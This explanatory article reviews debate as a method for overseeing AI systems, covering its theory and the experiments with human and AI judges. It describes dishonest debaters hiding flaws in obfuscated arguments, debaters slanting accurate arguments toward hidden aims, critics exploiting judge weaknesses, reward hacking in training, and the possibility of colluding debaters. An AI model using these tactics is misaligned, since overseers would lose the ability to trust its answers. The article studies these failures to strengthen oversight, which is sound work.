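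"AI Safety via Debate" also describes a game in which two people debate whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. They can see the picture, but the judge can't. Each debater can say anything but can reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that a blade of grass would have more green above or below that spot, and Bob needs another lie. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, although they played only informally. The pixels were also hard evidence, which many real disputes lack.

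### Halving a disagreement

An opponent who can choose which step to dispute can save a weak judge a lot of work. Suppose Alice says the 1,024 numbers in a ledger add up to 500,000, and Bob says they don't. The judge has time to look up one number but not to add them all.

Alice must first state the total of each half of the ledger, and the two totals must add up to 500,000. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of the two halves' totals must be wrong too. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits it into two groups of 256. After ten halvings one number is left, and the judge looks it up. Apart from that, the judge has only done ten simple additions. A ledger with a million numbers would need only 20 halvings.

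If Alice is lying, she can choose which total to falsify, but at least one must be wrong, and she must commit to both before Bob picks one. If she is telling the truth, every total she gives is correct, so Bob loses whichever he picks.

Bob is useful because he knows where to look and gains by pointing there. If the ledger had one wrong entry and the judge picked a half at random each time, the chance of reaching that entry would be 1 in 1,024. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle a dispute about how many primes are below a very large number.

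The judge can read even less if Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation and Bob names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits (single zeros or ones) the judge must read. For a calculation with about a billion simple steps, the judge reads at most 33 bits, of which 30 identify the disputed step and three give its inputs and output. Alice still has to write out the results of all the steps, and Bob has to find the wrong one.

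### What unlimited debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues proved that a debate with perfect play before a fast judge can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe. ("Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, and a "fast" judge has a similar limit on time.)

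One such question is who would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both players were perfect. Two perfect players could settle it by playing, and the judge would only have to check that they followed the rules and count the score. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE includes problems far harder than those a fast judge could solve alone or check after hearing one expert's solution.

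The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a mistake, and that the judge always decides the last step correctly. No real debater is like this, and Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy.

Computer scientists had studied rival experts before. In *Making Games Short* (1997), Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed that a judge with little computing power can settle PSPACE questions in fewer exchanges when two experts with unlimited computing power argue opposite sides than with the usual one-expert methods. *Refereed Delegation of Computation* (2013), by Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum, shows how a customer who sends a calculation to several servers she doesn't trust can find the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

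Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted expert can convince a fast checker of the right answer to any PSPACE question, without a second debater. But his method needs an exact mathematical description of the problem. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why this doesn't carry over to supervising AI, where the right answer often depends on human judgment. For example, nobody can write down exactly how a lawyer decides that a clause is unfair. The theory of debate treats her judgment as a black box that people can question without knowing how it works.

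Human judges may also not judge as the theory assumes. They may reject a good argument because they dislike its conclusion, or lose track of a long debate even if they can follow each step. A much stronger debater might tell lies that a weaker one can't refute. If the judge's opinion still changes with every statement at the end, which is easy to measure, the debate isn't working.

### Flaws that nobody can find

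*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they needed the debaters' help.

Dishonest debaters soon found ways to win, so the researchers changed the rules. To prevent evasion, they made debaters list their claims explicitly. When debaters used a vague word and later chose whichever meaning suited them, the researchers introduced cross-examination. An AI debater's opponent can question a saved copy of that debater about an earlier statement, and the copy doesn't know how the debate continued. A liar who hasn't worked out the details in advance will probably give inconsistent answers. People can't be copied, but a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

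None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments. The researchers could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

A small example from logic shows how to build one. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks some statement, A, that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

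Exactly one of these claims is wrong. If A is true, the second claim is wrong, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is wrong, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition isn't met. Bob knows this, but he can't say which claim is wrong without knowing whether A is true. If he guesses, Alice can split the claim he picked in the same way, using another statement that nobody can settle. After ten rounds her argument has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

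In the ledger dispute, Bob could find the wrong half by adding up the numbers. Here his chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024, no better than the judge's would be without him. He knows Alice's argument has a flaw because he knows F is false, but he learned that from outside her argument, so it doesn't help him locate the flaw.

Something similar happens with a 617-digit number called RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller factors. Alice claims that it has no factors below a certain size and none above it. Bob can be sure she is wrong, but he can't say which claim is false without knowing roughly how large the factors are, and nobody has published a practical way to find them. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. The false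 physics arguments were more worrying because they looked like honest ones.

Judges can't simply distrust long arguments with many necessary steps, because honest arguments are often like that too. A dishonest Bob can respond to an honest one by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere, although he can't find it. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees that nearly every step anyone checks is correct. In some of the honest physics arguments, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure about individual steps to reach the right verdict.

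An expert who has worked on hundreds of similar problems may find an argument suspicious but be unable to justify her suspicion to a judge step by step.

Barnes and Christiano hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by steps that a person can follow, even if there were far too many to read. They concluded that a judge can rely only on arguments that are short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few of them. Later designs have tried both approaches.

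### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes the first approach. Alice must write out every step of her argument in enough detail for a person to check it, so she can no longer hide an error in a claim she hasn't yet explained. Bob reads the whole argument and names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

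If the argument has 1,024 steps, Bob may have to check all of them, but the judge still checks only one. An honest debater needs only a little more computing than the task itself requires, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Because the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument, a lawyer could help train a system to draft long contracts while reading only a few sentences of each.

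The design also allows for disagreement between people. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says 75% of people would agree that it has a clear flaw. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close to 75%.

For questions like this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that the honest side will win at least 60% of debates. Taking the majority result of 101 independent debates on the same question would raise that to about 98%. The conclusion must also not be too sensitive to small changes in people's judgments. If it is twice as sensitive, the judge has to ask about four times as many people.

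The drawback of this approach is the amount of writing it requires. A programmer would have to document every part of her code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For many questions, no argument of a manageable length would satisfy a layperson. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justified in feeling 90% confident far more often than they can write out a justification that anyone could check.

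The theory also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. It allows for random disagreement among people, but it doesn't solve the problem of mistakes that most people share.

### Putting odds on each claim

Prover-estimator debate is a different design in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to choose an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows that this removes the advantage of an obfuscated argument.

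Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's two claims about A and F is true and that each has a 50% chance, which would make her conclusion false. If Alice then picks a claim and says that 50% is too low, a simplified version of the scoring gives her half a point if the claim is true and takes away half a point if it is false. The uncertainty that protected her from Bob applies here too. She doesn't know which claim is true, so her average gain is zero and she can't beat him.

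An honest Alice who knows the answers can win because she can see which of Bob's estimates are too high and which are too low. Bob needs only moderately more computing than Alice if she divides each claim into just a few parts. The known upper limit on the computing he needs grows about eightfold with each additional part.

But this design also rejects some true arguments. Suppose Alice has a correct argument that depends on 1,000 true claims. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimate for each claim is then 99.9%, only a tenth of a percentage point too low, but he has rejected her conclusion completely. Alice can point only to tiny errors, so she gains almost nothing. An honest Bob would give the same estimates for an obfuscated argument, so the scoring can't distinguish the two cases.

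To win, Alice therefore needs an argument in which small errors in individual claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. A conclusion based on many independent experiments may have it, but a mathematical proof usually doesn't. The researchers suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims with computer-checked proofs in Lean, and use this kind of debate for everything else.

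The guarantee covers only the average result over many questions, so lies can still win on some. It also depends on Alice settling on a strategy first, since the strategy Bob needs to beat her may depend on hers in complicated ways. The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

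*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed the limits about averages and about who settles on a strategy first. In its design, Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too fragile, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one part at random, using a formula that favours the parts that matter most, and they debate it in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the remaining claim.

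Suppose Alice and Bob agree to accept a statistical assumption if a majority of 99 published papers support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong and there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 must be false examples. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of catching her, slightly more than a quarter. He doesn't need to know in advance which papers she has misrepresented.

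If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one false example is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

| Papers that Alice says support the assumption | False examples if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds one | Chance that ten different checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 | At least 1 | At least 2% | At least 20% |
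| 55 of 99 | At least 6 | At least 11% | At least 72% |
| 66 of 99 | At least 17 | At least 26% | At least 96% |
| 80 of 99 | At least 31 | At least 39% | Over 99% |

The rules set a limit on how fragile an argument may be. If they require at least a one in four chance of catching a lie, Alice may argue from 66 papers but loses with 50, even if all 50 are genuine. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable when each part depends on an uncertain human judgment, since people should be suspicious of a conclusion that one slightly wrong judgment could overturn.

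The chance of catching a lie shrinks when the parts of a claim need debating too. With five rounds and a one in four chance in each, Bob is guaranteed only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a liar. To be 99% sure of catching one, the judge would have to repeat the debate about 4,700 times. That is a lot of work for one question, but far less than checking everything, which would mean examining about 9.5 billion claims if each claim had 99 parts.

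Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. If Alice is right, can answer every part correctly, and has a sufficiently robust argument, she always wins. If she is wrong, Bob has at least a fixed chance of catching her, however cleverly she lies. This holds for each individual question, and Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice, which should make training more stable.

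This design makes the error in the ledger harder to find. Each total depends on both of its halves being right, so choosing a half at random picks the one with the error only half the time in each round. Over ten rounds, Bob's chance of finding the error falls to 1 in 1,024. He does better in the original game because he can work out which half is wrong, but the newer design is for questions where he can't.

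### A limit on these designs

Li and colleagues also proved that no other design can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Suppose Alice has no more robust argument in the example with five rounds and a one in four chance in each. Bob and the judge would then need to consult human judgment at least 922 times in total to be right 95% of the time, even if Bob is honest and helps as much as he can.

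Suppose Bob and the judge can check only a few of the many claims at the bottom of the argument. However they choose, some claims will be unlikely to get checked. If errors in those claims would change the conclusion, Bob and the judge will usually see the same thing whether Alice is right or wrong.

A better design would therefore need to use information about how people make judgments, beyond the answers they give. Shamir's method depends on examining how a calculation works, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could examine human judgment in the same way. They leave open whether more limited knowledge of it would help.

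The requirement for robust arguments also raises doubts about how much the opponent contributes. An honest Bob in this design only does a calculation and makes a random choice. He no longer needs any insight into what is wrong with Alice's case, so the judge's computer could do his job.

Chen and colleagues do without the opponent. They object that debate requires two equally capable AI systems and a reason for one of them to be truthful. In one of their designs, a single system proves that it has carried out a task correctly, and the judge spot-checks a few of the human judgments the system relied on. This works if a small fraction of wrong judgments would not change the result. They suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and using the majority answer.

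Their method also has a drawback, because someone must specify the whole procedure exactly before the system starts, whereas Alice can develop her argument as the debate goes on. If a result depends on every judgment being right, the judge would have to check them all. Earlier researchers had proved that no method with a single system can avoid this in every case.

### Will training find the honest strategy?

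A proof that honesty wins doesn't show that an AI system will learn to be honest. A chess player can know that a position is winning and still not find the winning moves. Irving and colleagues worried that training could cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters might become honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them could then start lying again and win.

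*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. After each debate they learn the verdict but not the true answer. In some of the paper's constructed problems, opposed debaters could not learn to answer correctly, but cooperating debaters could after a fixed number of mistakes. When the debaters cooperate, one still raises objections, but chooses them to help both find the truth.

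A few wrong verdicts can also lead debaters to make many more mistakes. In ordinary machine learning of this kind, 100 wrong labels need not cause many more than 100 additional mistakes. Lechner and colleagues found debate problems where wrong verdicts multiply the number of mistakes. Debaters who would make ten mistakes with a perfect judge could make on the order of 1,000 if the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. These are worst cases, so real training may go better, but the judge's errors matter more than the proofs about perfect judges suggest.

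### What else the judge comes to believe

A debate may have other effects even if the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can often choose between several accurate arguments that would all win. The rules reward winning, so they give the debater no reason to prefer one over another. A debater with some other aim could choose the argument that also serves it.

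Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. A debater could prove this with evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. Every statement might be accurate, and the opponent might have no reason to object, because the cause of the damage wasn't the question. In Holland and colleagues' mathematical model, biases too small to affect the verdict can add up to a clear message over a long debate.

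One proposal is to let the opponent challenge a consistent slant across many statements, as well as individual errors. This reduces the problem but gives the judge more to check, and it works only against the kind of bias studied. A city council could still rightly close a bridge but come away blaming its maintenance crew, although nobody had argued in the crew's defense.

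## Do debates between AI models lead judges to the right answer?

Debates between AI models have often led judges to the right answer, but mainly when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, or when one of them was better than the judge at spotting mistakes. Otherwise debate usually made little difference, and some AI judges became less accurate.

### Early experiments

Irving and colleagues included a small experiment in their 2018 proposal. In one example, two AI systems saw a picture of a 5. One argued that it was a 5 and the other that it was a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to a weaker AI judge. The judge was right 89% of the time after six rounds, compared with 59% when it saw random pixels, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* (2024).

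Language models couldn't yet argue well, so the next experiments used human debaters. Alicia Parrish and colleagues published a null result in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They then tried two rounds of argument, which didn't help significantly either.

Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed. The researchers also compared AI debaters with more skilled human ones, some of them from a university debating team. Debate worked better with the humans, but consultancy worked worse, presumably because a more skilled adviser can mislead a judge more effectively when unopposed.

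Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, helped judges reach the right answer. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Two copies of the same model defended different answers for three rounds, and a program marked every quotation that matched the story, so the judge knew which ones were real.

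| Share of correct decisions | Judge alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit, so the amount of reading doesn't explain why judges did better after debates. Because the debaters were copies of one model, the last column also shows how often the true side beat an equally able opponent.

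The true side's advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the one another model rated most persuasive. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, where it helped advisers defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones.

### Why a hidden text matters

The marked quotations were hard evidence, and if a debater quoted a misleading line, its opponent could quote the line after it. This is close to the most favourable case in the economic models, where every fact is known to someone who gains by revealing it.

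But some of the gain probably came from learning what was in the story. An AI judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the whole story, compared with 76% after a debate.

A very capable AI system would probably also reason better than its judge and know more mathematics, and the judge couldn't close that gap by reading a document. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Only three sets had a hidden text. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and one of them included pictures. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones.

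Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine sets of questions. Compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and even then a judge who could read the text did better. On the other questions, debate gave at most a small advantage, and only to judges that were weaker than the debaters but not too weak. Kenton and colleagues suggest that AI judges may lack practice at judging debates, because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly.

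### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, since half the advisers defend a wrong answer. Figures from a later experiment show how much this matters. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people whether claims about Covid-19 were true, before and after they heard from AI advisers. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after consultancy. Separating the consultancies by which answer the adviser defended gives a different impression:

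| What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser defending the true answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser defending the false answer | 61% | 37% |
| A debate | 63% | 70% |

Judges were much more accurate after a debate than after hearing only the false side, and much less accurate than after hearing only the true side. By these figures, a single adviser who defended the true answer about 70% of the time would have left judges as accurate as a debate did, assuming they reacted to it as they did to hearing one side. They might trust the adviser more if they knew it was usually right, which would make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

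In a fairer arrangement, called open consultancy, the adviser chooses its own answer. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were as convinced when the adviser chose a wrong answer as when it chose a right one. When they added an opponent, judges became slightly less likely to accept right answers and much less likely to accept wrong ones.

Whether adding an opponent helps depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose an opponent makes the judge reject 3 more of every 100 right answers and 30 more of every 100 wrong ones. The judge will then make fewer mistakes overall only if the adviser is wrong more than about 9% of the time.

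### When a critic helps

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge could see the whole problem and a proposed solution, with no text hidden from it. In the debates, it also heard from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the model that had written the solution.

The main measure was macro-F1. If the judge approves *R* right solutions, rejects *W* wrong ones and makes *M* mistakes of either kind, then

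macro-F1 = ½ [2*R*/(2*R* + *M*) + 2*W*/(2*W* + *M*)]

The first fraction measures how well the judge recognises right solutions, and the second how well it recognises wrong ones. For example, if 60 of 100 solutions are right:

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 60% | 0.375 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.495 |
| Recognises 80% of right solutions and 80% of wrong ones | 80% | 0.795 |

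Under macro-F1, a judge who tosses a coin scores higher than one who approves everything, although neither knows anything about the solutions. A reader raised this objection to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 blog post that added mathematics problems to the original programming and logic ones. The reader suspected that debate might look better than consultancy only because it made judges less inclined to approve. The researchers responded by also giving the differences in plain accuracy.

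The next table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for three kinds of judge: one that saw only the solution, one that also saw the proposer's defence of it, and one that saw a full debate with the critic. The last column shows how many percentage points more accurate judges were after a debate than after consultancy.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy difference |
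|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 72 | 77 | 91 | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62 | 62 | 77 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 66 | 69 | 83 | +7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 79 | 78 | 79 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 73 | 74 | 74 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 64 | 54 | 69 | +2.5 |
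| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 75 | 68 | 75 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 63 | 54 | 58 | +1.5 |

In three of the original five pairings, the gains were 14.0 to 15.7 points in macro-F1 but smaller in plain accuracy, at about 8 to 11 points. The larger Qwen pair's gain on programming also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions, falling from 14.0 points in macro-F1 to 7.3 when the instructions were simpler.

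In mathematics, debate beat consultancy for two of the three pairs, but this is weaker evidence for debate than it first appears, because consultancy made all three judges worse than they were after reading the solution alone. For the gpt-oss pair, the judge did only as well after debate as after reading the solution alone.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less once they could read a critic's opinion. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict on a programming problem, it had worked through the solution itself 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% with one. Since both conditions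 failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

Even the more successful judges may not have checked very carefully. Their scores were within about 3 points of the critic's own, as they would be if the judges had simply copied its verdicts. In the blog post, Elasky and colleagues report that on programming problems the larger Qwen pair's judge scored 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. They conclude that the judges were probably mostly accepting the critic's verdicts without checking them. The critic is more likely to be wrong on hard problems, so difficulty could explain part of the gap between the two scores.

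Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who read only the solution and that statement reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate in 94–99% of cases. The statement helped mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions, without making them reject many more right ones. On programming problems, adding a second adviser who defended the solution did not have the same effect, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

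### Judges with strong opinions

Many people already have an opinion when a debate starts. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. People with mainstream views can still misjudge specific claims. For example, someone who trusts masks might reject the true claim that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. It beat consultancy by 15 points in the mainstream group, but only because consultancy had made that group less accurate. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

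Debate helped the mainstream group mainly by misleading them less often than consultancy did. They corrected 43% of their initial mistakes after debates and 42% after consultancies, but they abandoned only 13% of their initially right answers after debates, compared with 36% after consultancies. Hearing from an opponent seems to have made people less likely to be persuaded of something false, but not much more likely to accept the truth.

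People were overconfident after both debates and consultancies. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancies, considerably worse.

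The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3%, which is below chance, to 57.6% after debates, but it didn't rise after consultancies. However, the debate and consultancy groups finished only 9 points apart, with fewer than 100 people in each, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

Debate looked more helpful when the researchers combined individual answers and gave confident people more weight. Measured this way, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss a debate before they answered again brought no further improvement.

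Weaker AI judges had mixed results. Of the models given no instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Several others hardly changed, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, and small ones may have trouble evaluating a stronger model's arguments.

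The researchers also told some AI judges to start from a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But judges were instructed both to keep to their assigned view and to revise it if they heard good reasons, so these results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

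### Debaters who don't believe their own side

A model that defends an assigned answer may believe the opposite. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether this affects how well it argues. They asked four models for their views on 300 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another before a weaker AI judge, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite one.

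Models won more often when they defended their own view. This fits the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least if defending a view one doesn't hold counts as lying. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those against the debating model's own view as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

Experiments in which models defend assigned answers might overstate truth's advantage against an AI system that sincerely believes something false, or one that has had a lot of practice at deception. Two copies of a model have the same general ability, but if the model believes the true answer, the copy defending the false one may argue less well. The true side could then win partly because its advocate is sincere.

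When researchers described a judge whose opinions conflicted with a model's own and let the model choose which side to argue, it tended to choose the one the judge would prefer. In debates where the models took turns, the model that spoke second had a significant advantage, whichever side it argued.

### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments used debate to help a judge decide, but the original aim was to train AI systems to give honest answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained models to win debates about texts hidden from the judge. The training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training models to persuade the judge without an opponent did not make the judge more accurate.

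Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a substitute for training that takes fewer resources in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers selected those that a weak AI judge scored highest. On programming problems, stronger selection made solutions more convincing but less often correct. When the researchers added a critic, stronger selection improved accuracy instead. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference. The main experiments used only 28 problems, so they could have missed a modest effect.

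*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of debate training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge rewards a model for answers the judge approves of. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task well. This is a serious risk when the model becomes better than its judge, because it can learn which wrong answers the judge will accept.

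In the experiment, the same model played both a solver, which wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which tried to persuade a judge that each solution was wrong. The judge was a smaller model that did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. If six votes approved a solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

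The researchers used the correct answers to measure the results but not to set these rewards. For comparison, they also trained one model without a critic and another using the correct answers directly.

| How the model earned its reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's approval, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's approval, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

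Debate raised accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points, but that closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training without a critic and training with the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising after the peak while accuracy fell, a clear sign of reward hacking.

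This stability would be valuable in practice because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. They would need a method that doesn't get worse if they train too long.

In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who attacks every solution as strongly as possible. Their aim is an honest solver, so they accept that the critic may lie as long as the solver still learns to give correct answers.

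Debates between AI models sometimes lead judges to the right answer. But critics trained without limits can learn to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of finding real mistakes, as Wells and colleagues found in 2026. Limits on the critic prevented this from ruining the training, but they may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

### Truth or extra information?

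None of these experiments compared a debate with an equally long neutral summary of the facts, so they can't fully separate the effect of opposing arguments from the effect of extra information.

The experiment with hidden stories still provides some evidence that truth has an advantage, at least where a program can confirm quotations. Both debaters had read the same story and had the same number of words, yet the one defending the true answer usually won, and won more often as both became more persuasive. But human judges were already right 60% of the time without help, so the true answer must often have looked more plausible before anyone defended it.

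The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could already see all the text, so any gain had to come from assessing it better. However, the critic's verdict was useful in itself, because the critic was often better at judging than the official judge. Someone could get much of the same benefit by asking a more capable assistant for its opinion, as long as that assistant had no reason to lie.

Training with debate gives better evidence that opposition itself can help. By the end of training, the critic attacked nearly every solution, so the judge could learn almost nothing from whether it objected. The judge could benefit only from the content of its objections, or from solvers writing more careful solutions because the critic would attack them.

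The evidence is less clear on whether the critic has to improve along with the solver. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that training against a fixed critic worked no better than training without one, and sometimes worse. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that an unimproved critic was nearly as useful as an improved one. One possible reason for the difference is that selecting the best of ten or twenty solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than long training does, since a model that trains for long enough may learn which mistakes a fixed critic misses.

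### Judges much weaker than the debaters

These results are limited evidence about AI systems much more capable than their judges. In the 2026 training experiment, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model it was supervising started slightly below that level and ended at about 75%, so it never got far ahead of the judge.

The researchers also tried a weaker judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. With only a critic, it became unreliable sooner than the normal judge. When the solver could reply to the critic, the solver's accuracy returned almost to the level it reached with the normal judge. An extra round can make up for some weakness in the judge, though one experiment can't show how large a gap further rounds could close.

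Joshua Engels and colleagues studied larger gaps in ability between AI systems in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). One system supervised another in four games, including a debate game. Debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap, but in every game supervision failed more often as the supervised system became stronger.

Human judges were probably at the largest disadvantage in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, because they knew little about the topics and the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy improved after a debate, but they were still wrong about 42% of the time. Training a model on verdicts with that error rate would reward many bad answers.

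The tasks were also easier to judge than many that matter in practice. Researchers chose questions with known answers, and most debates were short. The results are weak evidence of how well debate would work for a long research plan, where a debater could use an obfuscated argument whose flaw nobody can find. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the University of Oxford, told Quanta Magazine that debate may work for something like mathematics but that many other questions need much more nuance.

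Researchers haven't tested debate training on a model that has secretly learned to deceive. Kenton and colleagues tried a milder test by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, probably because solving the problems correctly was an easier way to win. Honesty might not be easier for a model that is good at deception, and the two sides might even cooperate to fool the judge.

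Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of AI to judge the next, which would keep the gap between judge and debaters small. People would then write the rules, check samples and look for failures instead of judging the debates themselves. But if one generation of judges consistently misses a certain kind of mistake, the model it helps to train could miss it too when it becomes the judge.
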